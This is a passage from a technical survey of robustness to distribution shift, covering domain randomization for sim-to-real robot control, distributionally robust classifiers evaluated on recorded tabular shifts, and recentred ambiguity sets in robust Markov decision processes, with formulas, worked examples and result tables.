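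To test this, Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints of the simulated robot, an effect that no parameter in training could reproduce. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomization, two collapsed and the third made no forward progress. They propose instead drawing a small neural network with random weights for each practice run and using it to turn the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres. Policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 m/s, a little under half the commanded speed.

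On the real robot, policies trained with ordinary randomization and policies trained with random torques tracked speed about equally well on the laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then gave the robot different feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat. The policies trained with ordinary randomization all fell, while those trained with random torques all stayed upright. The kind of variation in training clearly mattered here, but these trials do not show whether wider ranges in ordinary randomization would have helped.

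The usual advice is to improve the simulator before widening the randomization ranges. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing only the remaining uncertainty, using plausible combinations of values. This moves the centre of the range towards the real machine's dynamics. Some methods for decision processes shift their uncertainty sets in a similar way.

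### Ranges that grow during training

Automatic domain randomization starts with narrow ranges of simulator settings and widens them as the policy improves. He and Xu report that OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube. Starting with easy simulators helps because a policy that fails everywhere learns little from its attempts. Lee warns against advancing such a schedule too quickly and recommends keeping some of the earlier, easier cases in training.

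This procedure mainly makes wide ranges easier to learn. It does not measure how the simulator differs from the real machine, so the final width depends on what the policy can master in simulation. In the corner example, suppose sliding off carries a heavy penalty and the range widens whenever the car stays on the track. The car can always stay on by slowing down, so the range would keep growing until the car barely moved. A rule that also required a minimum speed would stop the widening earlier, but the stopping point would still not depend on the real track's grip.

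### Ranges fitted to recorded data

Offline domain randomization uses recordings from the real machine to choose the distribution of parameters before training. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that fits a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each of the N recorded transitions consists of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s_i'$. The method chooses the distribution that makes these transitions most likely:

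$$(\hat\mu,\hat\Sigma) = \arg\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[p_{\xi}(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

Here $p_\xi$ is the probability density of the next state in simulator ξ. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

The theory assumes that the real machine is one of the possible simulators, with parameters ξ*, and that the transitions are independent draws. It adds four conditions:

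- **Regularity.** The density $p_\xi$ is bounded and changes continuously with ξ.
- **A bounded search.** The possible values of μ and Σ form a closed and bounded set.
- **Positive probability.** Every recorded transition has at least some fixed positive density under every distribution the method could choose.
- **Identifiability.** In the situations that the data cover, only a distribution concentrated entirely on ξ* reproduces the behavior of the real machine.

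Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the fitted distribution converges in probability to a single point at ξ*. If the log-likelihood of every transition also changes at a limited rate with μ and Σ, the distribution converges almost surely, meaning with probability 1.

Convergence in probability also holds under weaker conditions, including dependent data from a stable process and densities that approach zero slowly enough. If the recordings do not identify ξ*, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that explain the observed situations equally well. For example, even long recordings of a robot walking only on dry floors may contain little information about wet floors.

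Earlier theory gives a reason to concentrate the distribution. In 2022, Chen and colleagues bounded the gap between the best possible reward on the real machine and the reward earned there by a policy trained with uniform randomization over M possible simulators. This gap is the target regret, measured in reward instead of loss. Fickinger and colleagues tighten the bound to the order of M³ log(MH) for runs of H steps and simulators that differ clearly from one another. Doubling M therefore raises the bound more than eightfold, although the gap itself may grow more slowly.

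The two convergence theorems concern the fitted distribution and give neither a rate of convergence nor a bound on the policy's reward. With little data, the width of the fitted distribution can be misleading. Suppose, in an example not in the paper, that every outcome equals ξ plus noise with variance 1. The likelihood allows a separate draw of ξ for each transition, so the fitted variance of ξ is the sample variance minus 1, or zero if that is negative. With ten transitions, the fitted variance is exactly zero about two times in three. The policy would then be trained on a single value of ξ, with no allowance for shift, even though the estimate of that value still has a standard error of 0.32.

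The fitted range can also be too wide. If the real noise has a variance of 4 but the simulator uses 1, the fitted standard deviation of ξ approaches $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, even though ξ never varies. The width here measures scatter missing from the simulator, which may differ from the uncertainty about ξ. The fitted range therefore still needs testing on the machine or on separate recordings.

Fickinger and colleagues cite experiments on standard benchmarks in which policies trained with DROPO, a method of this kind, transferred better than policies trained with uniform randomization. Other methods adjust the distribution during training by running policies on the real robot, which provides new evidence but can be unsafe.

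### A safety limit broken by a small error

Many robots must keep a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. The natural extension of domain randomization requires the average cost over the simulators to stay within that budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this approach fails even though every simulator is close to reality.

The robot chooses once between two actions, bold and mild, and then stays forever in one of two states, active or idle. In the active state it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a safety cost of 1 at every step, and in the idle state both are zero. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the active state with probability ½ + ε, and the mild action with probability ½. On the real machine, both probabilities are higher by ε. The simulated and real outcomes of either action are therefore only ε apart in Wasserstein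 distance.

Let ε be 0.01 and let each step count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Reaching the active state then has a total cost of 9. The budget is 4.59, the expected cost of the bold action in simulation.

| Action | Expected cost in every simulator | Expected cost on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.59 | 4.68 |
| Mild | 4.50 | 4.59 |

Training selects the bold action, which earns the most reward and just meets the budget. On the real machine it exceeds the budget, and only the mild action is safe. The same happens for any positive ε up to ¼. Reweighting the simulators cannot help, because they all contain the same error and the real machine lies outside their range.

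For a small ε the violation is small too, at about 2% of the budget here. As and colleagues prove a general limit on it:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(\hat p_{\xi},p^{*})(s,a)\big].$$

C is the expected total cost and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. $L_C$ is an upper bound on how fast the expected future cost changes with the state, and $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. In the example, the last term equals the excess cost, 0.09. Reducing the budget by that amount would have ruled out the bold action.

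The real distance between simulation and reality is unknown, so SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever several randomized simulators disagree about the next state. The policy can still exploit parts of the task where they agree. As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. On both machines, ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both settings.

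The additional caution did not lower the reward in these tests. The four-legged robot performed about as well with either method. The race car received a higher reward with SPiDR, because ordinary randomization often made it overshoot its target. The tests included only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the four-legged robot.

Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect substitute for their distance from reality. If the physics is nearly deterministic and every simulator leaves out the same effect, they will make the same wrong prediction and the penalty will be close to zero. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the predictions vary by some minimum amount and that the real machine is not too far from the randomized simulators. An engineer who relies on this guarantee therefore still has to judge how far reality might differ from the simulators.

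## Robust classifiers tested on recorded shifts

Census, bank and taxi records contain shifts that have already happened, so researchers can train a classifier on one state or mix of people, test it on another, and see whether a robust method would have helped. Many of the DRO methods in these tests measure the shift with a divergence instead of a Wasserstein distance, so the ambiguity set contains only reweighted versions of the training data.

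### Weights in place of movement

Let $r_i$ be the weight of training example i, meaning its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. DRO with a divergence solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)\quad\text{with}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i r_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and ρ is the radius. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game between a learner, who chooses the model, and an adversary, who chooses the weights. The weights must average 1, so the adversary takes weight from examples with low losses and gives it to examples with high ones.

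Three versions are common:

- **The chi-squared divergence** uses f(r) = (r − 1)².
- **The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** uses f(r) = r log r.
- **CVaR** has no ρ and instead caps every weight at 1/α. The worst case is then the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples, the same kind of average that Londschien took over environments.

Their scales differ, so a radius means little until it is translated into a concrete change. The table does this for a group that makes up 10% of the source, giving the smallest radius, or the largest α, that covers each target.

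| Share of the group in the target | Chi-squared ρ | KL ρ | CVaR α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

Some shifts lie outside the set at every radius. If the source has nobody over 60, reweighting it can't produce a target with people over 60. Reweighting also can't change a recorded person's outcome, so it can approximate a conditional shift only where similar people in the source had different outcomes.

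### Why the worst-case error selects the same classifier

A classifier's error rate is its average 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correctly classified one. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error over a divergence ball rises with the ordinary error until the worst-case error reaches 1. Below that point, minimizing either error selects the same classifier.

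The reason is that the 0-1 loss has only two values. The adversary has no grounds for preferring one misclassified example to another, so all of them receive the same high weight and all the others the same low one. The worst case therefore depends only on how many errors there are. For the chi-squared divergence and an ordinary error of e, it is

$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}.$$

With ρ = 0.5 and e = 0.10, each misclassified example has weight 3.12 and each correctly classified example has weight 0.76, so the worst-case error is 0.312. With e = 0.12, the worst-case error is 0.350. The formula holds until e reaches 1/(1 + ρ), where the weight on correctly classified examples falls to zero. Above that value, the worst-case error is 1.

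| ρ | Worst-case error if e = 0.10 | Worst-case error if e = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.770 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

A larger radius makes both classifiers score worse but never reverses their ranking, much as a larger Wasserstein ball left the newsvendor's order quantity unchanged. At ρ = 9 the criterion gives them the same score. A learner can thus assume a very large shift and still choose the same classifier as one who assumes none.

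The theorem also implies that anyone who validates settings by their worst-case error on held-out source data will choose those with the lowest ordinary error there, even though the procedure looks like a test of robustness.

### Surrogate losses and outliers

Training algorithms rarely minimize the 0-1 loss itself, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. They use a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss, which is larger when the model is more confident in a wrong answer. The adversary can then weight errors differently, so the simple argument above no longer applies.

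Hu and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model, robust training with the common surrogate losses still has a solution that classifies exactly like the best classifier for the source distribution. They also show that, with finite data and a restricted model, robust training for a two-class problem amounts to empirical risk minimization (ERM) with a steeper loss, in that any point where robust training can settle is also one where ERM with that loss can settle.

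With the KL divergence, the weight of an example is proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where ℓ is its loss and γ generally falls as the radius grows. Let m be the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one, so that the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At γ = 1 the weight is proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by the slope of the logistic loss gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of the exponential loss. An example with a margin of −5 then influences the fit 148 times as much as a borderline example with a margin of 0, compared with about twice as much under the unweighted logistic loss.

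If the model is restricted, a steeper loss can change which classifier is chosen, but the new choice may make more errors. Suppose classifier A misclassifies 10% of the examples, with a surrogate loss of 3 on each, and has a loss of 0.1 on each of the rest. Classifier B misclassifies 12%, with a loss of 1.5 on each, and has a loss of 0.25 on each of the rest. The average losses are 0.39 for A and 0.40 for B, so ERM selects A. With ρ = 0.5, the worst-case losses are about 1.01 and 0.69, so DRO selects B. But B has the higher error rate on the source and, by the theorem, the higher worst-case error rate too. DRO would provide real protection if the surrogate were the loss that matters in use, as squared error often is in regression.

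The steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to outliers. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the model has its highest losses on those examples. They make up 1% of the data for ERM, but 20% of the data for CVaR with α = 0.05. Assuming a larger shift gives the wrong labels more weight. Distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), a method from 2021, addresses this by leaving out a small share of the highest-loss examples before computing the worst case. The user has to choose that share, and if it is too large, the method may discard a genuine minority that the model predicts badly.

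### Weights on groups

The equivalence depends on the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues remove that freedom by having the user sort the examples into groups, for instance by class, sub-category, time or place. Only the shares of the groups may change, and the data within each group keep their distribution. With the chi-squared divergence and a moderate ρ, the worst-case error becomes

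$$R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2},$$

where R is the ordinary error, $R_g$ the error in group g and $p_g$ the group's share of the source. The second term is the standard deviation of the error between groups, so the criterion now penalizes a classifier that does much worse on some groups than on others.

The two models from the first section show the effect if one reads their losses as error rates. Model A has an error rate of 0.1 on the group that makes up 90% of the source and 0.9 on the group that makes up the other 10%, while model B has an error rate of 0.3 on both.

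| | Ordinary error | Worst case, weights on examples (ρ = 0.5) | Worst case, weights on groups (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

When the weights are on groups, B is the better choice once ρ exceeds 0.25, which corresponds to the crossing point found earlier, a 25% share for the second group. No radius makes B the better choice when the weights are on examples.

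Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear classifiers on eight data sets, using the KL divergence and a radius of 0.5. They trained classifiers to withstand changes in class shares on all eight, and changes in sub-category shares on four. The table gives error rates in per cent for three of the class-share tests. The worst case is the highest error that any allowed change in class shares could cause, estimated by reweighting held-out test data.

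| Data set | Condition | ERM | DRO, weights on examples | DRO, weights on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | No shift | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| | Worst case | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter recognition | No shift | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
| | Worst case | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satellite images | No shift | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| | Worst case | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Without a shift, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with weights on individual examples had a higher average error than empirical risk minimization (ERM) in all twelve tests, and it lowered the worst-case error in only two. Hu and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to outliers is the cause. DRO with weights on groups lowered the worst-case error in eleven tests but raised the error without a shift in eleven.

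These results show how much error comes from assuming too little or too much shift. On the Adult data, a classifier trained without allowing for shift has a worst-case error 11.3 points higher than one trained for a radius of 0.5, but the second classifier's error is 3.4 points higher if no shift occurs. With sub-categories of letters, these differences are 9.1 and 16.7 points. In seven of the twelve tests, training for shift reduced worst-case error by more than it raised error without a shift. However, each classifier's worst-case error is measured on the target that is worst for that classifier, and real targets are rarely that unfavourable.

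### Which kind of shift the records contain

Tests on recorded shifts came later for tabular data than for images and text. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift. It reports that robust methods can narrow the gap between source and target performance, but that they also lower accuracy on the source. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model whose accuracy falls from 90% on the source to 80% on the target still does better on the target than one that falls from 80% to 78%.

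Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* that existing tabular benchmarks consist mainly of covariate shifts. They compare the deployed model's loss with that of the best model for the target, which is target regret expressed as a ratio. When this ratio is close to 1, retraining on the target would gain little.

To find out which kind of shift caused a drop in performance, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two domains on inputs that occur in both. Let $R_S(X)$ and $R_T(X)$ be the model's expected loss at input X in the source and in the target, and let C be a distribution over the common inputs. The rise in loss then splits into three parts:

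$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[R_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_S]}_{\text{inputs, source to common}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[R_T-R_S]}_{\text{conditional shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_C[R_T]}_{\text{inputs, common to target}}.$$

A second classifier, trained to predict which domain an input came from, supplies the weights for C. Inputs that it can't confidently assign to a domain count as common.

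Suppose young people make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. The model's loss on them is 0.1 in both, while its loss on older people is 0.2 in the source and 0.4 in the target. The total loss then rises from 0.12 to 0.34. If C has equal shares of young and old, the three parts of the rise are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.09, so conditional shift, the second part, accounts for a little under half. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, since the last part would be only 0.03 if older people had kept their source loss. The method also needs labelled target data, so it can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to decide in advance what to prepare for.

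*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary and robust methods on natural shifts in tabular data. The November 2024 version covers five data sets and 60,000 configurations, each a combination of a method and its settings. An August 2025 revision expanded this to eight data sets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Liu, Cai and colleagues report an earlier count in which 169 pairs showed a significant drop in performance, and conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of those pairs.

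Missing variables explain some of these shifts. A model trained in California performed worse in Puerto Rico, and the conditional shift was largest for occupations that require language skills. The two places have different official languages, but the model had no information about which language people spoke. Adding this information, which a larger radius would not have supplied, improved performance in Puerto Rico.

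### Why the radius mattered less than the model

The robust methods in this study did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance varied widely with the type of shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues then examined the DRO methods in detail and found that the underlying model and the way of selecting its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that related target performance to the kind of model, the distance, the radius, the type of shift and the validation method. The kind of model mattered most, with tree ensembles outperforming linear models and neural networks. An ambiguity set that helped with one outcome, such as income, could fail to help with another, such as public health insurance. DRO did not reliably improve performance even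 in the worst-performing state, where it should be most likely to help.

One likely reason is that the worst-case weights do not resemble any real target. Namkoong's group trained a DRO model on Californian data and found that its worst-case distribution did not match the other states. They also trained two kinds of boosted trees on the worst-case distribution of KL-DRO. Accuracy improved in the worst of 50 target states but dropped a lot across the states as a whole. The assumption was over-conservative for these recorded shifts, and most states lost accuracy for protection that only a few needed.

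Restricting the set to plausible shifts may help, but only if the restriction is right. For a shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, Namkoong compared sets that allowed changes in the outcome and only some of the inputs. Performance depended heavily on which inputs the set included. The learner could discover only from target data that the largest conditional shift involved income.

The radius may still matter for a particular target. If one target needs a small radius and another a large one, the average effect across targets can be close to zero even though the wrong radius hurts performance on both. A single slope for the radius would also miss a best value in the middle of the range.

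### Scores for the worst group

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) is a newer comparison on five data sets, which cover income, bank deposits, credit defaults, online purchases and taxi rides. An attribute with two values, such as sex, combines with the two possible outcomes to form four groups. The mean score is the average accuracy over the four groups, and the worst score is the lowest accuracy in any of them. Both are averaged over several attributes and then over the data sets.

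| Method | Mean group accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.14 | 44.67 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 72.88 | 46.03 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 72.75 | 45.95 |
| DRO, CVaR | 69.10 | 45.62 |
| DRO, chi-squared | 70.00 | 47.82 |
| DRO, KL | 69.03 | 43.22 |

Chi-squared DRO's accuracy was 3.15 points higher than the ERM network's in the worst group and 2.14 points lower on average. It improved worst-group accuracy on four of the five data sets. About two thirds of the drop in average accuracy came from the taxi data, where the mean fell from 75.27% to 68.27%. Boosted trees with no protection against shift came within two points of chi-squared DRO's worst-group accuracy and had higher average accuracy. KL-DRO gave erratic results. On the taxi data, for example, its worst-group accuracy averaged 47.93% over three runs, with a standard deviation of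 23.68 points.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because Kim and colleagues trained the ERM network and the boosted trees themselves but took the DRO scores from a 2025 study by Tong and colleagues. The mean score also differs from accuracy without a shift, because it counts all four groups equally, however rare they are. In the shopping data, about 85% of visits end without a purchase, so a classifier that always predicted "no purchase" would be right about 85% of the time on the source but have a mean group accuracy of 50%. A loss of two points in mean score is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy DRO would lose if the target matched the source.

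Methods that put weights on groups did far better. One such method, GEORGE, divides each class into clusters and minimizes the loss of the worst cluster. Its worst-group accuracy was 62.89%, and its mean accuracy was 72.69%, slightly above ERM's. Kim and colleagues applied a similar objective to TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables that makes predictions from labelled examples supplied as context. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.94% to 72.57%, and mean accuracy from 73.75% to 79.31%. These results agree with Hu and colleagues' finding that the structure of the set is the deciding factor.

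The estimated groups can also be wrong. In tests on transfers between three states' census data, the adapted TabPFN raised average worst-group accuracy from 64.17% to 68.32%. But on the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.86% to 66.43%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clusters found in the Massachusetts data may not have matched the groups used for evaluation in Michigan, since a version given the true groups recovered the lost accuracy.

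### What tuned results leave out

Researchers who tune the radius usually report one result per method, at the radius that performed best on validation data. If those data resemble the target, this radius is roughly right, and the results don't show how much a wrong one would hurt performance. If they resemble the source, the selected radius can be too small. Liu, Cai and colleagues found that source and target performance rise together only when covariate shift dominates, which was not the case for most of their source-target pairs. When DRO only matches ERM, therefore, the ambiguity set may have had the wrong shape, or it may have been suitable but used with a poorly chosen radius.

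A direct test would hold the trained model fixed and vary the target. For changes in group shares this takes no new training, because a model's error on any mix is the weighted average of its group errors. Kim and colleagues derive the change in loss as

$$R_T-R_S = d\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,A,$$

where d is half the sum of the absolute changes in group shares, $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest group losses, and A lies between −1 and 1, depending on whether the shift favours the harder or the easier groups. Comparing models trained with several radii in this way would give the cost of every wrong radius, but it requires the error of each group, and a mean and a minimum are not enough.

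In some additional experiments, Kim and colleagues vary an assumed shift. One version of their method has a radius that limits how far each example's internal representation may move. As this radius rose from 0 to 1, worst-group validation accuracy on the Adult data stayed between 70.37% and 70.44%, so the amount of movement assumed hardly mattered within this range.

The number of clusters mattered much more on some datasets than on others. Adding clusters generally enlarges the ambiguity set, because the adversary can then redistribute weight in more ways.

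| Clusters per class | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five data sets, mean (%) | 79.31 | 77.42 | 75.97 | 75.09 |
| Five data sets, worst group (%) | 72.57 | 68.37 | 63.90 | 61.39 |
| Census data within states, mean (%) | 79.21 | 80.00 | 79.53 | 79.70 |
| Census data within states, worst group (%) | 71.06 | 72.99 | 72.22 | 72.59 |

On the five data sets, increasing the number of clusters from two to eight lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points, although accuracy stayed well above the unadapted model's 47.94%. On the census data, the number of clusters made little difference. Excess caution may not be the only cause of the decline, since smaller clusters also give noisier estimates of the loss. Kim and colleagues chose two clusters per class using the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the source data separate into clusters and uses no target data.

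## Moving the ambiguity set towards the target instead of enlarging it

A ball centred on the source that is large enough to contain the target extends just as far in every other direction. If the target is 4 units from the source, the ball needs a radius of 4, and most of what it contains is far from the target. If the learner has an estimate of the target that is off by 1 unit, a ball of radius 1 around that estimate is enough. The smaller ball has a sixteenth of the area in a plane and about a millionth of the volume in ten dimensions. A worst-case learner must guard against every distribution in the set, so it usually loses less accuracy with a smaller set that still contains the target.

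Distribution shift often changes how common each group is in the data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that a target with the same groups in different proportions can be far from the source, so a small ball around the source does not contain it. Its ambiguity set instead allows small movements around inputs observed in the target and mixtures of the input–label relationships from several sources.

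### Robust Markov decision processes

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of set comes from sequential decisions. In a Markov decision process, an agent in state s chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics. The value $V_P^{\pi}$ of a policy π is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. (This γ has nothing to do with the γ of anchor regression.) A robust Markov decision process replaces the single P with a set $\mathcal P$, and the agent solves

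$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ V_P^{\pi}.$$

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the dynamics.

In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build $\mathcal P$ from a separate ball for each state and action. The ball contains all next-state distributions within a total variation distance R of its centre, so reaching any of them from the centre means moving at most a share R of the probability. The adversary moves this probability from the best next states to the worst one.

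An example, not from the paper, shows why the centre of the ambiguity set matters. A robot can take a long route, which is always worth 6, or a shortcut, which is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. The shortcut is open 50% of the time in the source and 80% of the time in the target. A ball around the source needs a radius of 0.3 to reach the target, and 0.4 to leave a margin of 0.1. With a radius of 0.4, the shortcut is open only 10% of the time in the worst case, which makes it worth 1. The robot therefore takes the long route and earns 6, although the shortcut would earn 8 on average in the target. No other radius would help, because the shortcut is worth only 5 even at the centre of the ball. A ball of radius 0.1 around the true target gives the shortcut a worst-case value of 7, so the robot takes it.

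### Estimating the target dynamics

The learner in this study has some recorded transitions from the target, but usually too few to estimate the dynamics well. It also has side information, meaning known limits on how the target can differ from the source:

- **Distance.** The next-state distributions differ by at most d, in total variation or Wasserstein distance.
- **Moments.** The averages of certain features, such as velocity, differ by at most β.
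- **Density ratio.** No next state is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source.
- **Shared parameters.** Both domains follow the same formula, and only a few of its parameters differ.

Engineers can sometimes derive such limits from calibration or from a manufacturer's tolerances for friction, payload or motor strength. For each state and action, the estimate is the distribution q that makes the recorded transitions most likely among those the side information allows:

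$$\hat P = \arg\max_{q}\ \sum_{s'} N(s')\log q(s')\quad\text{such that } q \text{ satisfies the limits relative to } P_S,$$

where N(s′) counts how often the target moved to s′. Without limits, this gives the observed frequencies. If the robot tries the shortcut five times in the target and finds it open every time, the unrestricted estimate is 100%. A distance limit of 0.3 brings it down to 80%. The learner then places a ball around the estimate and finds the best worst-case policy.

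Awad and colleagues bound the loss from using an estimate. Let δ be its largest total variation error over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{4\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The gap compares the learned policy with the best policy for a ball of the same radius around the true target. When R = 0, it is the target regret. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the gap is 400δ. No policy's return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.025 for every state and action.

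Side information helps by reducing δ. If the target is known to be within distance d of the source, δ is at most 2d even with hardly any target data. But the source is already within d of the target, so this bound is no reason to move the centre. The result is stronger when the source and target differ in only $d_0$ parameters, because a radius proportional to $\sqrt{d_0/n}$ then covers the target with high probability after n observations of each state and action. Reducing the number of unknown parameters from 100 to 4 therefore shrinks the radius fivefold.

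### How the two centres compared

The experiments cover six standard tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The study divides CartPole into 240 states and replaces its physics with artificial transitions. In the source, each action leads to one randomly chosen state about 10% of the time and to another about 40% of the time. These two probabilities are swapped in the target. The distance between source and target is about 0.30, calculated here from the published settings.

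The recentred method used a radius of 0.1. The source-centred method used 0.1 plus the true distance, or about 0.40, so its adversary could redirect 40% of the probability after every action. By the same calculation, the source-centred radius would be about 0.56 in the Frozen Lake task and 0.67 in the Cliff Walking task.

In CartPole, the source-centred policy performed poorly on the target. The recentred method did best with a separate density-ratio limit for each next state. That version also beat four other learning methods, two of which reuse source data. Adding side information gave better results than using target data alone, even when both estimates started from the source dynamics.

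These results show how well the method can work with nearly perfect side information, because the study set every limit from the true target. The most successful limits were the true density ratios plus 1, so anyone who knew that rule could recover the target without any data by subtracting 1 and multiplying by the source probabilities. Some of the source-centred method's disadvantage comes from having no target observations.

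### A linear program with a known kind of shift

Knowing which part of the distribution can change also makes the ambiguity set smaller. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) shows this with the problem of choosing a number x between −1 and 1 when the loss is cx. The best x is −1 if c is positive and 1 if c is negative, but the learner sees only a forecast z, where c equals z plus noise. It chooses x to minimize the 0.8-quantile of the loss.

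Let z and the noise both have variance 1. The 80% quantile of the noise is 0.84, so the learner chooses −1 if z is above 0.84, 1 if z is below −0.84, and the cautious answer x = 0 in between. In the target, the mean of z rises from 0 to s, but c is still z plus the same noise. This is a pure covariate shift. A learner that knows this keeps its thresholds, and the chance that it answers 0 is

$$\Phi(0.84-s)-\Phi(-0.84-s),$$

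where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As s grows, the forecasts become more decisive and the cautious answer becomes rarer.

The worst-case ball contains every distribution in which the means of c and z have moved by a combined distance of at most R. In the target both have moved by s, so R must be √2·s to include the target. But the ball also contains distributions in which c has fallen and z has risen, and in the worst of these c is 2s lower than the forecast suggests. The learner therefore chooses −1 only if z exceeds 0.84 + 2s, although z averages only s in the target.

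| Shift s | Chance of x = 0, shift structure known | Chance of x = 0, ball (published formula) | Chance of x = 0, ball (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The published formula allows the forecast to mislead by R and the geometry of the ball allows √2·R, but the trend is the same with either. Some answers of 0 are justified, because a forecast near zero is too weak to act on. The needless caution is the difference between the ball's column and the structured learner's, and all of it comes from guarding against a conditional shift that does not occur.

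### An expected shift in the mean

Anchor regression, too, uses a set centred on the source. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, introduced targeted anchor regression for learners who expect a particular change in the anchor variable. The learner supplies an expected mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the anchor's new value ν, and the method minimizes the worst loss over

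$$\{\,\nu : \mathbb{E}[(\nu-\mu)(\nu-\mu)^{\top}] \preceq \Sigma\,\}.$$

Unlike the set in ordinary anchor regression, this one can have any centre and any elliptical shape.

The earlier worked example, in which an outside force moves X by t, shows how much this can reduce the loss. Suppose the learner expects t = 5 and prepares for values within τ of it. The best model now has an intercept, which corrects the average error caused by the expected shift. Its slope is the anchor regression slope with γ = τ². The following losses come from the example's equations.

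| Method | Loss if t = 5 | Loss if t = 0 | Loss if t = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, τ = 0 | 3.00 | 28.00 | 103.00 |
| Targeted, τ = 1 | 3.22 | 14.33 | 47.67 |
| Targeted, τ = 5 | 4.71 | 4.85 | 5.26 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 25 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 4.85 |
| Causal coefficient | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

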